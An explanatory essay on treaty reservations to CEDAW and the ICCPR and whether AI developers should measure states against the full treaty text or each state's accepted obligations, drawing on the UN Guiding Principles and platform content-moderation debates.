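# How globally deployed AI models should handle national reservations to human rights treaties

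## Treaty reservations and where an AI model meets them

A reservation is a formal statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the legal effect of some provisions for itself. Governments have attached reservations to most of the main United Nations human rights treaties, on matters including marriage, nationality, punishment and speech. Two states can therefore belong to the same treaty but have different obligations under it. This mainly concerned diplomats and international lawyers until companies began offering the same general-purpose AI models in most of the world's countries. A model that explains women's rights to a user in Kuwait, or drafts a petition for a user in Niger, has to work from some standard, even if nobody deliberately chose it. That standard could be the treaty as written, the treaty as that state accepted it, or whatever the user wants.

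### How a state joins, and what it can attach

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. First its representative signs, which signals that the state intends to join and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's aims in the meantime. The state is bound by the treaty as a whole only when it ratifies, after any approval its constitution requires. A state that never signed can accede, which has the same effect as signing and ratifying, and a state formed from the break-up of another can succeed to its predecessor's treaties.

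The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a reservation as a "unilateral statement, however phrased or named", by which a state "purports to exclude or modify the legal effect of certain provisions" as they apply to it. A state has to enter a reservation when it joins a treaty, before the treaty binds it, but may withdraw it at any time afterwards. The Convention contains the general rules on reservations, which the UN secretariat's *The Practice of Human Rights Treaty Bodies with Respect to Reservations* (2005) sets out for the human rights field.

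The words "however phrased or named" matter because governments also attach other kinds of statement to treaties. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of jurists for codifying international law, defines an interpretative declaration as a statement that "purports to specify or clarify the meaning or scope" of a treaty or part of it (quoted by Right to Education). An understanding, a term the United States favours, is much the same and records how the state reads a clause. A declaration may also do something unrelated to meaning, such as accept an optional complaints procedure. None of these should reduce the state's obligations under the treaty, and any that does is a reservation, whatever the state calls it. The commission's guide, as published in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*, has a separate heading for a hybrid, the conditional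 interpretative declaration, in which a state joins the treaty only on condition that its own reading holds.

Algeria's case shows how hard it can be to tell a reservation from an interpretive declaration. On ratifying the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) in 1989, Algeria declared that it interpreted the clause on equal rights of spouses as "in no way impairing the essential foundations of the Algerian legal system". The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* records three reactions. Germany treated the statement as an interpretation, and put on record that it understood Algeria not to be restricting its duty to secure equality between spouses. Portugal concluded that Algeria's declarations amounted to reservations and were invalid. The Netherlands came to the same view of the declaration on spouses. On the Portuguese and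 Dutch reading, a model that reports "Algeria made no reservation on marriage" is legally wrong, even though Algeria called its statement a declaration.

Portugal and the Netherlands then objected, which means that, as parties to the treaty, they formally stated their opposition to the reservation. Objections seldom have dramatic effects. Both governments added that the treaty would still enter into force between them and Algeria. *Reservations to International Human Rights Treaties*, a doctoral thesis (Augustauskaitė-Keršienė, 2026), finds that objecting states overwhelmingly do the same, even when they call a reservation incompatible with the treaty's essential aims. Whether such a reservation is valid is a separate, contested question.

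### Two treaties and their reservations

Two treaties supply most of the examples that matter for AI models. The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW), adopted by the UN General Assembly in 1979, requires states to end discrimination in public life, work, nationality, marriage and other areas. The ICCPR, adopted in 1966, covers the classic liberties, including life, fair trial, conscience, speech, assembly and the vote. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) lists 189 parties to CEDAW and 175 to the ICCPR as of 30 April 2026. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR) of 1948 is better known, but it is a resolution rather than a treaty, so it has no parties and states cannot enter reservations to it.

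Roughly 53 states, a little over a quarter of the parties, have a reservation to CEDAW. The UN Treaty Collection's status record, the United Nations' *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women*, gives the current wording of every statement. About 60 states have statements they haven't withdrawn, but some of these only declare a view or an intention. The count of reserving states is fairly reliable, though the exact figure depends on how one classifies a handful of ambiguous statements.

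That total makes the disagreement look larger than it is. States most often exclude Article 29, paragraph 1, which allows a dispute between two parties to go to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. Thirty-nine states have opted out of it, as the treaty expressly permits. China's entire reservation is that it "does not consider itself bound by paragraph 1 of article 29". At least 17 of the 39, including Brazil, Indonesia and Viet Nam, exclude only this clause. Such a reservation is procedural and leaves every right in the treaty unchanged. A model would therefore be wrong to soften its account of women's rights in China because the country has a reservation to the women's convention.

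The reservations that do change the substance mostly concern three articles. Article 9, paragraph 2, gives women equal rights with men over the nationality of their children. Kuwait reserves the right not to implement it, because under the Kuwaiti Nationality Act a child takes the father's nationality. Jordan, Lebanon, Malaysia, Qatar and the Bahamas also exclude the paragraph. Article 15 covers equality before the law, and its fourth paragraph covers freedom to move and choose a home. Niger accepts that paragraph only as it applies to unmarried women.

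Roughly two dozen states have substantive reservations to Article 16, on marriage and family life, more than to any other article. Egypt is unusually explicit about what its reservation protects. It explains that under sharia a wife needs a judge's ruling to divorce, "whereas no such restriction is laid down in the case of the husband", and presents this as part of a balance in which the husband must maintain the wife and she keeps full control of her own property. Other states have different reasons. Israel exempts the personal status laws of its religious communities where they depart from the article. Malta rejects any reading of the article that would oblige it to legalize abortion. South Korea's reservation covers only the right to choose a family name.

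States without Muslim majorities also enter reservations. The United Kingdom's ratification excludes succession to the throne, the peerage, the affairs of religious denominations and anything done to ensure the combat effectiveness of its armed forces. Lesotho's reservation protects its law on chieftainship.

General reservations name no article and give priority to another body of law. Saudi Arabia states that it is "not under obligation to observe the contradictory terms" where the convention contradicts the norms of Islamic law. Pakistan's accession is "subject to the provisions of the Constitution of the Islamic Republic of Pakistan". This statement is separate from Pakistan's reservation on disputes, but Austria treated it as a reservation. Oman excludes every provision not in accordance with sharia and with the legislation in force in the country.

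Specific reservations are easier for an AI system to handle than general ones. A developer can store the fact that Kuwait excludes Article 9, paragraph 2, and a model can look it up. A lookup doesn't work for Saudi Arabia's general reservation, because working out what it excludes means first settling what Islamic law requires on each point. Augustauskaitė-Keršienė notes that at least 19 schools of Islamic jurisprudence developed in the religion's first four centuries, and that their conclusions differ. A model that confidently states which articles of CEDAW bind Saudi Arabia has therefore taken a position on Islamic law, probably without telling the user.

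There is no equally clean count for the ICCPR. The Dutch Treaty Database marks more than a hundred entries as having "reservations / declarations", but these include China and Cuba, which are not parties, and Czechoslovakia, which no longer exists. The label also covers declarations accepting that one state may complain about another, and notices of derogation, by which a government temporarily suspends certain rights in an emergency. Argentina's notice about its 2020 pandemic lockdown appears under the same heading as its actual reservation, and in 2026 the database logged Ukraine's notice of a 90-day extension of martial law as an "added reservation". An expert would notice the error, but a model that repeats the label would give its user a false answer from an official source. Counts by article are safer. The Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *Reservations and declarations made by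 State parties* (2017), which leaves out the inter-state complaint declarations, shows 17 states with a statement on Article 20, the ban on war propaganda and incitement to hatred.

### The United States package

The United States attached the best-known set of conditions on the ICCPR when it ratified the treaty in June 1992. The set contains five reservations, five understandings and four declarations.

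The first reservation concerns Article 20 and protects free speech. The second reserves the right to impose capital punishment on anyone except pregnant women, including for crimes committed by people under 18. The third limits the United States' acceptance of the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment to what the US Constitution already forbids. The fourth excludes the rule that an offender should benefit if the law later reduces the penalty, and the fifth allows juveniles to be treated as adults in exceptional circumstances.

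The understandings are narrower. Under one, the Covenant permits the government to distinguish between people, even by race or sex, where the distinction is at least rationally related to a legitimate aim. Others cover compensation for unlawful arrest, the separation of accused from convicted prisoners, and a defendant's choice of lawyer and related trial rights. Under the last, the federal government will implement the Covenant where it has jurisdiction, and state and local governments will do so elsewhere.

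Of the four declarations, one accepts the inter-state complaints procedure, one urges other parties not to use the Covenant as a pretext for restricting rights, and one concerns control over natural resources. The remaining one declares that Articles 1 to 27, which contain all the substantive rights, are "not self-executing", so they do not by themselves give anyone a claim that a US court will enforce. This declaration probably matters more to an ordinary American than any of the reservations. An American who asks a chatbot "can I sue under the ICCPR?" needs to hear about it, and a model that looked only at the reservations would miss it.

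A reservation limits what a state owes to others under a treaty, but it does not make domestic law, so nobody can safely infer one from the other. The US death penalty reservation is an example. The Covenant prohibits executing people for crimes they committed as minors, and the United States reserved the right to do so. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids such executions, but the reservation stayed on file. The absence of a reservation does not show that domestic law complies with a treaty either. The United Nations secretariat reports that in 1994 the committee of experts that monitors CEDAW observed that some states had joined without any reservation even though their family laws did not conform to the treaty.

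### States that never joined

A reserving state has accepted the rest of the treaty, reports to its committee and can face criticism for falling short. A state that stays out has accepted none of it. Four states that matter to the AI industry, as the home of large developers or as large customers, divide in an awkward way:

| State | CEDAW | ICCPR |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed 1980, never ratified | Ratified 1992, with the package above |
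| China | Ratified 1980; excludes only the dispute clause | Signed 1998, never ratified |
| Saudi Arabia | Ratified 2000; general reservation, plus Articles 9(2) and 29(1) | Neither signed nor joined |
| United Arab Emirates | Acceded 2004; reservations to Articles 2(f), 9, 15(2), 16 and 29(1) | Neither signed nor joined |

The United States and Palau are the only signatories of CEDAW that have not ratified it. Saudi Arabia has ratified it, so even with one of the broadest reservations on file, it has accepted more duties under the treaty than the United States has. One can infer very little from this about how women live in either country. But a model that ranks governments by their reservations would have to omit the United States, because it is not a party to the treaty.

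Even the label "not a party" can be incomplete or out of date. China has not ratified the ICCPR, yet the Covenant applies in Hong Kong and Macao, to which Britain and Portugal had extended it before the handovers of 1997 and 1999. Oman acceded to the ICCPR in November 2025, and the Covenant took effect for it in February 2026, so a model whose training data ends before then will wrongly identify Oman as a non-party unless it can look up the current status.

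Non-ratification also creates a problem that reservations do not. For CEDAW, an instruction to apply "the version of the treaty this state accepted" gives a definite answer for Jordan, a disputed one for Saudi Arabia, and none for the United States, which has not ratified it. Whoever writes the instruction has to decide what to apply instead, such as domestic law, customary international law (the rules that bind states without any treaty), or the UDHR.

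### Four things a user or a company may ask for

How much a reservation should matter depends on what someone has asked the model to do. Sometimes they ask what the law is, for example whether Niger must let a married woman choose where she lives. A good answer explains that Article 15 gives men and women the same right to choose a home, that Niger accepted this for unmarried women only, and that what a court in Niamey would do is a separate question of domestic law. A model can report all of this without taking a side, provided it has the facts and keeps the three points distinct.

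A user may instead want a moral judgment. Many people who ask "Is it a human rights violation that a Kuwaiti mother cannot pass on her nationality?" want to know whether the practice is wrong, though the question may also be a legal one. Kuwait's reservation is relevant to whether Kuwait has broken a treaty obligation, but not obviously to whether the rule is fair.

Reservations also come up when users ask a model for help with drafting and advocacy. A lawyer may want the strongest possible petition against a nationality law, and a government official may want the strongest defence of it. Governments with reservations need this kind of writing because the CEDAW committee's guidelines require states to explain each reservation in their periodic reports and to give their reasons for keeping it. The text belongs to the person who asked for it, and readers will not normally take it for the model's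 own view.

The last kind of task is action. Here the important actor is usually the deployer, the company or government that offers a model to users or puts it to work, rather than the developer that trained it. Suppose a civil registry has a model sort nationality applications and reject those that rest on the mother's citizenship alone. A rejected applicant loses something concrete. She did not ask for an opinion, may not know that a model is involved, and receives no explanation that mentions Article 9. The reservation is one fact among several when a model explains the law, but here it corresponds to a rule that the system carries out against a person.

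### Whose state?

All of this assumes that it is clear which state's reservations are relevant, but often several states' are. Suppose a woman in Amman asks a legal-information chatbot about her children's nationality. A Danish charity runs the chatbot on a model from an American developer. Jordan, the user's state, has a reservation to Article 9, paragraph 2 of CEDAW. Denmark, the deployer's state, is a party with no reservation on file. The United States, the developer's state, never ratified the treaty. The paragraph is excluded, fully in force or not binding, depending on which state counts.

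For a question about what the law is, the sensible choice is the state the question is about, which need not be any of these three. If the woman in Amman asks about her sister's children in Kuwait, she needs to hear about Kuwait's reservation. For the other tasks the choice is less obvious. The user's location is a poor guide to nationality, and a migrant may be dealing with the laws of two or three countries at once. The deployer's state matters more when the deployer is itself a government, because human rights treaties bind states, and when a ministry uses a model to decide cases, the state is still deciding them. Private charities and AI companies are not parties to CEDAW, so they cannot violate it or invoke a reservation to it as a government can. Their duties come mostly from domestic law and non-binding international standards.

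Developers can choose from three broad rules. A model could measure every state against the full treaty text, regardless of its reservations. It could hold each state only to the obligations that state has accepted. Or it could apply whichever standard the user wants, within the limits the developer sets for all requests.

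## The case for following the treaty text

A developer that adopts the treaty text as its standard applies one rule to every country. Its model would judge Kuwait's and Denmark's nationality laws by the same CEDAW paragraph on children's nationality, regardless of Kuwait's reservation. Companies like uniform rules because they are simpler to run, but the stronger argument for this one concerns who holds human rights and what a company owes those people.

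A model that follows the treaty text must still state the law accurately. If asked what CEDAW obliges Kuwait to do, it has to mention Kuwait's reservation and explain that some authorities would hold Kuwait to the full text if the reservation is invalid. The choice of standard instead affects how the model evaluates a practice, which requests it helps with, and what it does to people when someone uses it to carry out a task.

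### Rights holders, states and companies

The argument starts from the claim that human rights belong to persons. According to the preamble of the ICCPR, its rights "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person". On this view, states did not create the rights by signing, and a state that declines an obligation does not remove the corresponding right. Under a trade treaty, by contrast, a state that keeps a tariff loses something itself, because its partners can keep theirs. When Niger accepted the freedom to choose a home only for unmarried women, married women in Niger bore the loss and no other government gave anything up.

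Most of the case for following the full text depends on the premise that people hold treaty rights whether or not their state agreed to them, and a lawyer can reject that premise. If a treaty right exists only because a state agreed to it, a married woman in Niger has no treaty right to choose her home, and a model that applies the full text to her is applying a provision Niger never accepted. Defenders of the full text can reply that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognized freedom of residence and equal rights in marriage for everyone in 1948, and that no state could enter a reservation to it. This reply is stronger morally than legally, because the declaration is a resolution rather than a treaty.

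The Future of Free Speech's *A framework of first reference* (2021) points out that neither the UDHR nor the ICCPR binds social media platforms, which are private entities. The same is true of AI developers, so an American developer cannot claim the US reservations to the ICCPR as its own. But this also counts against the case for following the treaty text, because a company has not ratified the treaty either, and the treaty alone gives it no duties. Most advocates therefore rely on the UN Guiding Principles to connect companies to the text.

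### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company

The UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. John Ruggie drafted them as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on the subject, and they are not binding law. *International human rights law in content moderation* (Di Stefano, 2025) explains that Ruggie separated a state's duty to protect human rights, which comes from international law, from a company's responsibility to respect them, which comes from a social norm.

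Under Principle 11 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies "should avoid infringing on the human rights of others" and should address any harm to rights in which they are involved. The official commentary adds that this responsibility exists "independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations. Advocates of following the full treaty text can cite that phrase, though it doesn't quite settle the matter. A reserving state isn't failing to meet an obligation on the excluded point, because it has none, and the drafters probably had failing governments in mind rather than reserving ones. Applying the phrase to reservations therefore extends its meaning, though in a natural way.

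Principle 12 covers "internationally recognized human rights", which means at least those in the International Bill of Human Rights (the UDHR, the ICCPR and the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights) and in the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work. It lists whole instruments, with no exception for provisions that a particular state has excluded.

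CEDAW is not on that minimum list. The commentary says that companies may need to consider further UN instruments, including those on women, when their activities affect particular groups. Meta's human rights policy names CEDAW among the additional treaties it relies on "depending on the circumstances", but Di Stefano notes that the policy does not specify those circumstances. The case for following the treaty text is therefore stronger for the ICCPR than for CEDAW. The gap is narrower because the UDHR and the ICCPR both protect equality between the sexes and between spouses, but neither has a clause on mothers and nationality as specific as the one Kuwait excluded.

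Under Principle 23, a company that works under many legal systems should obey the applicable law and respect internationally recognized rights wherever it operates. Where local law conflicts with those rights, it should "seek ways to honour the principles of internationally recognized human rights". According to the commentary, a company that cannot fully respect those rights should respect them as far as circumstances allow and be able to show what it did. It should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, wherever it operates. A company that follows Principle 23 therefore cannot rely on local law alone to decide what to do, although the principle is not an instruction to break the law.

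A reservation does not create a conflict of this kind. Kuwait's reservation is a statement to other governments and requires nothing of a chatbot. Its nationality act determines who is Kuwaiti but does not forbid a model to call the rule unequal. Unless some other law does, the company faces no conflicting requirement and has no reason under Principle 23 to depart from the full text. The conflict is real in the earlier example of a civil registry that uses a model to reject applications based on the mother's citizenship, because the law requires the registry to reject them. The company might honour the principle there by giving the applicant a written reason, sending the case to a human official, or turning down the contract.

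Under the UN's interpretive guide to the Principles, an adverse impact occurs when an action "removes or reduces the ability of an individual" to enjoy a human right. Rejecting an application does this, but accurately describing Kuwait's reservation does not. The developer has a responsibility too, even if the registry built the system, because under the Principles a company should try to prevent or mitigate harms directly linked to its products through its business relationships, including harms it did not contribute to.

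The US government has encouraged companies to use this standard. In a 2016 action plan, it urged businesses to treat tools such as the Guiding Principles "as a floor rather than a ceiling" (Aswad, 2021, *Taking Exception to Assessments of American Exceptionalism*). The US had attached five reservations to the ICCPR, but the standard it recommended includes the whole Covenant. The government probably wasn't thinking of its reservations when it made the recommendation.

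### From the Guiding Principles to platform rules

Social media companies were the first to face this question on a large scale. In April 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, reported to the Human Rights Council that companies should write human rights law directly into their terms of service and content rules. He called this "human rights by default". Its core is Article 19 of the ICCPR, which protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and permits a restriction only if it passes three tests:

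- Legality: the rule is public, and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it.
- Legitimacy: it serves one of a closed list of aims, namely the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals.
- Necessity: it is the least restrictive means of achieving that aim.

Evelyn Aswad, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, tested the idea on Twitter's hate speech rules in *The Future of Freedom of Expression Online* (2018). She concluded that companies could and should base their speech codes on Article 19, though she wanted more discussion of how to turn a law for states into rules for companies. Twitter's chief executive had already agreed in August 2018 that the company should base its values on human rights law. Meta adopted its human rights policy in 2021, and its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review the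 company's content decisions, has applied human rights law since its first rulings.

Benesch (2020), in *But Facebook's Not a Country*, makes the point about reservations most directly. After describing the "wall of fine print" that the United States attached to the ICCPR, she writes that companies are to respect human rights law "(without reservations)". The parenthesis is her own gloss, which Principle 12 supports only in that it doesn't mention reservations. She also goes further than the Guiding Principles, arguing that platforms should comply with the law rather than merely respect it, because they regulate more speech than any government does. She would still adapt the law for companies by removing national security from the reasons they may use for their own rules, since a company has no national security to protect.

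Kaye's most practical argument was that human rights law helps companies resist governments. A company that refuses a censorship order is in a stronger position if it can cite rights the government has accepted than if it cites its own rules. *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (douek, 2021) reports that Facebook made this kind of argument in August 2020, after Thailand ordered it to block a group of a million members that criticized the king. Facebook blocked the group but invoked human rights law and said it would challenge the order.

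The argument is much weaker where a state has a reservation. A company can remind a government of its promises, but Kuwait never promised to let mothers pass their nationality to their children. The full-text rule therefore loses its best practical defence in the cases where it differs most from the alternatives.

Platforms are also an imperfect guide to AI models. A platform that removes a post silences the user who wrote it, whereas a user can still write a post that a model declines to draft. Article 19's protection of the freedom to seek and receive information applies more readily to models. A model that hid CEDAW's provisions from a user in Riyadh would be withholding the kind of information the article protects.

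### Article 20 and the American reservation

In most of the examples so far, following the full text gives people more freedom than their state accepted. Article 20 of the ICCPR has the opposite effect. Its first paragraph requires states to outlaw propaganda for war, and its second requires them to outlaw advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement "to discrimination, hostility or violence".

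The United States reserved against both paragraphs of Article 20. Under its reservation, the article neither permits nor obliges the country to pass laws or take other steps limiting the speech and association that US law protects. Aswad observes that this wording does not assert that Article 20 restricts more speech than the First Amendment allows. But by making it a reservation, the government showed it was worried that the article could be read that way.

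Suppose a user in Ohio asks an American developer's model for a speech urging a crowd to stop buying from shops owned by a religious minority. Shoppers may lawfully buy elsewhere, so US law very probably protects the speech. A developer committed to the full treaty text has to ask whether the speech is incitement to discrimination. If it is, the model should refuse, even though the US government rejected the treaty's rule against such incitement.

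The developer would not violate the First Amendment by refusing, because it restrains the government, not private companies. Strossen (2021), in *United Nations Free Speech Standards as the Global Benchmark*, adds that platforms exercise their own First Amendment rights when they decide what to carry. Her point concerns platforms, but if it also holds for models, Principle 23's guidance on conflicting law does not apply. The remaining objection is political, since a private company would be imposing on Americans a limit that their government declined to accept.

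Article 20, which the United States reserved against, is one of the parts of the Covenant that critics and supporters of running platforms on human rights law both apply to companies. Even *Expert Governance of Online Speech* (Dvoskin, 2023), which criticizes the whole attempt, accepts that companies ought to act on speech that international law prohibits. Article 20 tells states what to prohibit by law, and companies cannot legislate, but few people in this debate use that to argue that the article is irrelevant to companies.

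Benesch keeps both bans but reads them narrowly. In her account, "war" means only a war of aggression that violates international law, which excludes civil wars and struggles for self-determination. "Propaganda", however, covers more than direct calls to fight. The drafters chose it over "incitement" to cover repeated messages that turn one people against another over time. Any restriction must also pass the three tests of Article 19.

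On that reading, a model could probably still write a newspaper column in favour of bombing another country's weapons plants, because a ban on one column would be hard to justify as necessary. But a model can also produce several thousand posts in an afternoon, all in invented voices, that portray a neighbouring people as vermin and demand an invasion. Those posts look much more like what the drafters feared. Before refusing to write them, though, the model would have to decide whether the proposed war was one of aggression, and governments routinely disagree about that.

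Aswad argues that the hatred clause differs little from US law. Under the high thresholds UN experts have set for the clause, the speaker must intend to promote hatred publicly, the harm must be likely and imminent, and "hostility" must be more than a state of mind. States can satisfy the article with civil penalties rather than criminal ones. In 2011 the Human Rights Committee, the treaty body for the ICCPR, stated that any restriction under Article 20 must also satisfy Article 19. US law allows the government to punish true threats and intentional incitement to imminent lawless action. On this reading, much of the speech that Article 20 prohibits already lacks constitutional protection in the United States.

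Aswad does not claim that the two bodies of law fully converge, and they still differ on the speech in Ohio. If the speaker is standing outside the shops and means the boycott to start at once, the harm is intended and imminent, but it is also lawful. Even on Aswad's reading, a developer following Article 20 might refuse the request, while one following the US reservation would have no treaty-based reason to.

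Her argument also depends on particular interpretations. Many of the thresholds are recommendations by the special rapporteur, and the Human Rights Committee has sometimes asked for bans without mentioning those thresholds. In 2019, for instance, it recommended that Estonia prohibit the public denial or justification of genocide and didn't mention intent or imminent danger. Aswad treats such passages as shorthand and reads them together with the Committee's stricter statements.

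Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union who also wants platforms to follow UN standards, acknowledges that some parts of the UN materials permit and even require restrictions on hate speech, and that Kaye and other supporters have emphasized the parts that protect speech most. A developer that takes their advice is applying a preferred reading of the text, and for an American user the result is close to what the US reservation would produce.

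Benesch's and Aswad's arguments are also hard to combine. Aswad considers the gap between Article 20 and US law small largely because the harm has to be imminent. Benesch thinks imminence is a poor standard for online content, because by the time mass violence is imminent, it is usually too late to prevent it. Without that requirement, Article 20 covers much speech that US law protects, so a developer has to choose between acting early and staying close to US law.

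A company that follows treaty text also has to choose which treaties to follow. Article 4 of the UN convention against racial discrimination requires states to punish "all dissemination of ideas based on racial superiority or hatred", which looks considerably broader than Article 20 of the ICCPR. The United States has reservations to both articles. In 2013 the convention's committee narrowed its reading of Article 4 by requiring attention to the speaker's intention and the likelihood of harm. Benesch leaves the convention aside, partly because it is not in the International Bill of Human Rights. A company could leave CEDAW aside for the same reason, which supporters of following the full text would presumably not welcome.

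Benesch ends her article by asking whether companies unwilling to accept the whole law should have some equivalent of reservations. Kaye's approach already includes something similar, since he wanted companies to be open with the public about any departure from UN standards. A developer could announce that its model does not apply Article 20 to users in the United States, and explain why. That would be honest, but it would bring back the national exceptions that using a single text was supposed to remove.

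### Whether the text can decide cases

States wrote these treaties for states, in broad language. douek's proposed test is whether human rights law would make a platform's lawyer adopt a policy that the platform would not have adopted anyway. In hard cases the answer is often no, because the law permits several policies. Where everyone agrees, as on incitement to genocide, a company does not need a treaty to know what to do. Regional rules differ even on method. The EU's highest court has allowed orders that require a platform to filter content automatically, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids prior restraint of speech.

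This lets companies take the credit without changing their conduct, and Douek suspects this is why they signed up so readily. An AI developer could similarly announce that its model follows international human rights law, keep every existing behaviour, and find a respectable interpretation to support each one.

Aswad replies that the law offers far more guidance than its critics think. Since 2011 UN experts have assessed the wording of speech laws from every region and rejected phrases such as "glorification of terrorism" and "false information" as too vague. These assessments help people draft content rules, but they help less with the hardest choices, where douek's criticism is still mostly valid.

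The criticism is much weaker for the CEDAW provisions that most often draw substantive reservations. Equal rights over a child's nationality do not have to be balanced against other interests in the way freedom of expression does, because a law either gives mothers the same rights as fathers or does not. The text can be vague about what equality in marriage requires in a particular dispute, but it is clear enough when applied to Kuwait's nationality law or Niger's distinction between married and unmarried women.

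### Experts, companies and consent

Dvoskin has two complaints, one about what the Guiding Principles mean and one about power. She argues first that the Principles never asked companies to align their rules with treaties. An earlier UN draft, from 2003, would have given businesses the same general obligations as states. Companies and most governments opposed it, and the UN's human rights commission declined to endorse it. Ruggie then gave companies a different and narrower responsibility to win their support. International law also doesn't recognize a right to speak on someone else's platform, so it is unclear which right a company infringes when it removes a lawful post.

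Di Stefano answers that moderating content is part of what a platform does, so the company is responsible for any harm to rights that its moderation causes. She gives the example of disinformation, which international law generally protects but which can damage people's rights in an election or an epidemic. A company that acted only on speech the law prohibits would ignore that damage. More broadly, she thinks the critics rely on the traditional view that only states have human rights obligations, and she sees what they call the limits of the law as signs that the law is changing.

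Di Stefano makes the stronger argument about what the Principles mean, because a company can harm rights without breaking any rule written for states. But her example doesn't help someone who wants a model to apply the treaty text. She defends a company that restricts speech because of its effects on people, even though the treaty protects that speech from government restriction. Her example supports using treaties to identify the rights at stake and then asking how the company's own conduct affects them. Her claim that the law is still changing also concedes that it may not yet require what its supporters want.

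Dvoskin objects that human rights law gives experts the power to present their own choices as the world's values. Her main example is an April 2021 Oversight Board decision about a Dutch video of two people in blackface as Zwarte Piet, a traditional companion of Saint Nicholas. The Board found that human rights law would not let a state ban blackface in general, but that Facebook had met its human rights responsibilities by banning it. The Board relied on expert findings that such images cause objective harm, though it acknowledged that the opposite conclusion was possible. Dvoskin thinks that claiming the law already contains the public interest makes asking the public seem unnecessary.

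An AI developer is open to the same charge, perhaps more so. A few employees would decide what Article 20 means for everyone who uses the model, and most users would never learn that anyone had made a decision. Publishing the interpretation and the reasons for it, as the legality test requires, would make the decision less secret but would not give users a say in it. However, a developer that ignored the treaties would still need rules, and its employees would write those too. Even douek concedes that human rights law may be the least bad option.

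The objection most relevant to reservations is about consent. Supporters often say that human rights law deserves respect because nearly every state has agreed to it. But many states have reservations to its provisions on speech, and douek sees a tension between relying on states' consent and ignoring where they withheld it. In a 2007 dissent at the UN tribunal for Rwanda, Judge Theodor Meron concluded from the number and extent of these reservations that "profound disagreement persists in the international community".

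One partial reply is that only 17 states, about a tenth of the Covenant's parties, had a statement on Article 20 in the 2017 count. But this reply treats reservations as exceptions to a consensus, so it gets weaker as they accumulate, as they have on marriage under CEDAW. Supporters can instead return to the claim that people have rights whether or not states consent, but then they can no longer use state consent as a reason to trust the text, even for provisions that no state has reserved against.

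## The case for following each state's reservations

A developer that follows reservations would hold Denmark to the whole of CEDAW, and Kuwait to CEDAW without the paragraph on children's nationality. Its model would apply different standards in different countries, which is less tidy than using a single text. But a treaty is an agreement, so what it requires of each country depends on what that country agreed to.

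### Treaties bind by consent

Alain Pellet, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on reservations for 18 years, sets out the argument from consent in *Reservations to treaties and the integrity of human rights*. He accepts that human rights treaties benefit individuals directly, but argues that they do so only because states first agreed to them. People may also hold the same rights inherently or under customary law, but he calls that "quite a different issue" because it does not change what a state accepted when it joined the treaty.

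This answers the main premise of the full-text position without denying it. A married woman in Niger may well have a moral right to choose her home, but Niger does not owe her that right under CEDAW. If a model tells her that CEDAW gives her the right and doesn't mention Niger's reservation, she may base a petition on a provision that the government can answer by citing the reservation.

The Human Rights Committee argued in its General Comment 24 of 1994 that states have less freedom to make exceptions to human rights treaties than to treaties that merely exchange obligations, because human rights treaties exist for the benefit of people within a state's jurisdiction. The United States, Britain and France disputed the comment. Pellet replies that the Committee gives no legal reason for treating the two kinds of treaty differently.

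Court decisions have mostly been consistent with the argument from consent. Chung (2016), in *The Judicial Enforceability and Legal Effects of Treaty Reservations, Understandings, and Declarations*, reviewed roughly 650 US cases and 300 international ones. Only a fraction dealt with such conditions, including 47 US cases on the conditions in general and 14 international cases. US and international courts consistently enforced the conditions, except where an international court was applying a treaty that expressly prohibits them. US courts questioned a condition only in narrow circumstances, such as when the government had not properly communicated it to the other parties.

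A model that ignores reservations will usually be wrong about what a court would do. However, fourteen international cases is a small sample, and human rights courts have sometimes disregarded reservations they found invalid, as the European Court of Human Rights did with a Swiss one in 1988. For example, a prisoner in Texas might ask whether the ICCPR entitles him to a lighter sentence because the legislature has since reduced the penalty for his crime. The treaty's text does, but the United States excluded that rule when it ratified, so an answer based on the text alone would give him false hope.

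### Pellet's defence of reservations

The argument from consent shows only that reservations have legal effect, so a person could accept it and still regret that states make reservations. Pellet goes further, arguing that reservations serve human rights because they bring more states into a treaty while the law protects the treaty's core.

Until the middle of the twentieth century, the dominant rule was that a state could join a treaty with a reservation only if every other party accepted the reservation. The International Court of Justice moved away from that rule in its 1951 advisory opinion on the Genocide Convention, and the Vienna Convention later adopted a more flexible system. Pellet points out that the Court developed this system for a human rights treaty, and because of that treaty's special character, in response to critics who often argue that the system does not suit such treaties.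 The old rule did not guarantee a uniform treaty either, since a reservation that everyone accepted still created an exception.

A reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and this requirement protects the treaty's core. Under the commission's guide, a reservation fails this test if it affects an essential element so seriously that it "impairs the raison d'être" of the treaty. For treaties with many interdependent rights, the guide lists three factors: how the rights depend on each other, how important the provision is within the treaty, and how seriously the reservation affects it. Pellet thinks this leaves states room to adjust their consent on secondary matters. Britain's exclusion of succession to the throne from CEDAW is a good example because it affects very few people, but a mother's right to pass on her nationality is harder to call secondary.

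Pellet concedes that a treaty with reservations cannot have complete integrity. States that want it can ban reservations altogether, as they did in the European protocol abolishing the death penalty. CEDAW's drafters instead prohibited only reservations that are incompatible with the convention's object and purpose, which implies that a state may make others. That rule, in Article 28, is a difficulty for a developer that wants to follow the treaty text, because it is part of the text. It is also a difficulty for some reserving states, because critics rely mainly on it to argue that the broadest reservations are invalid.

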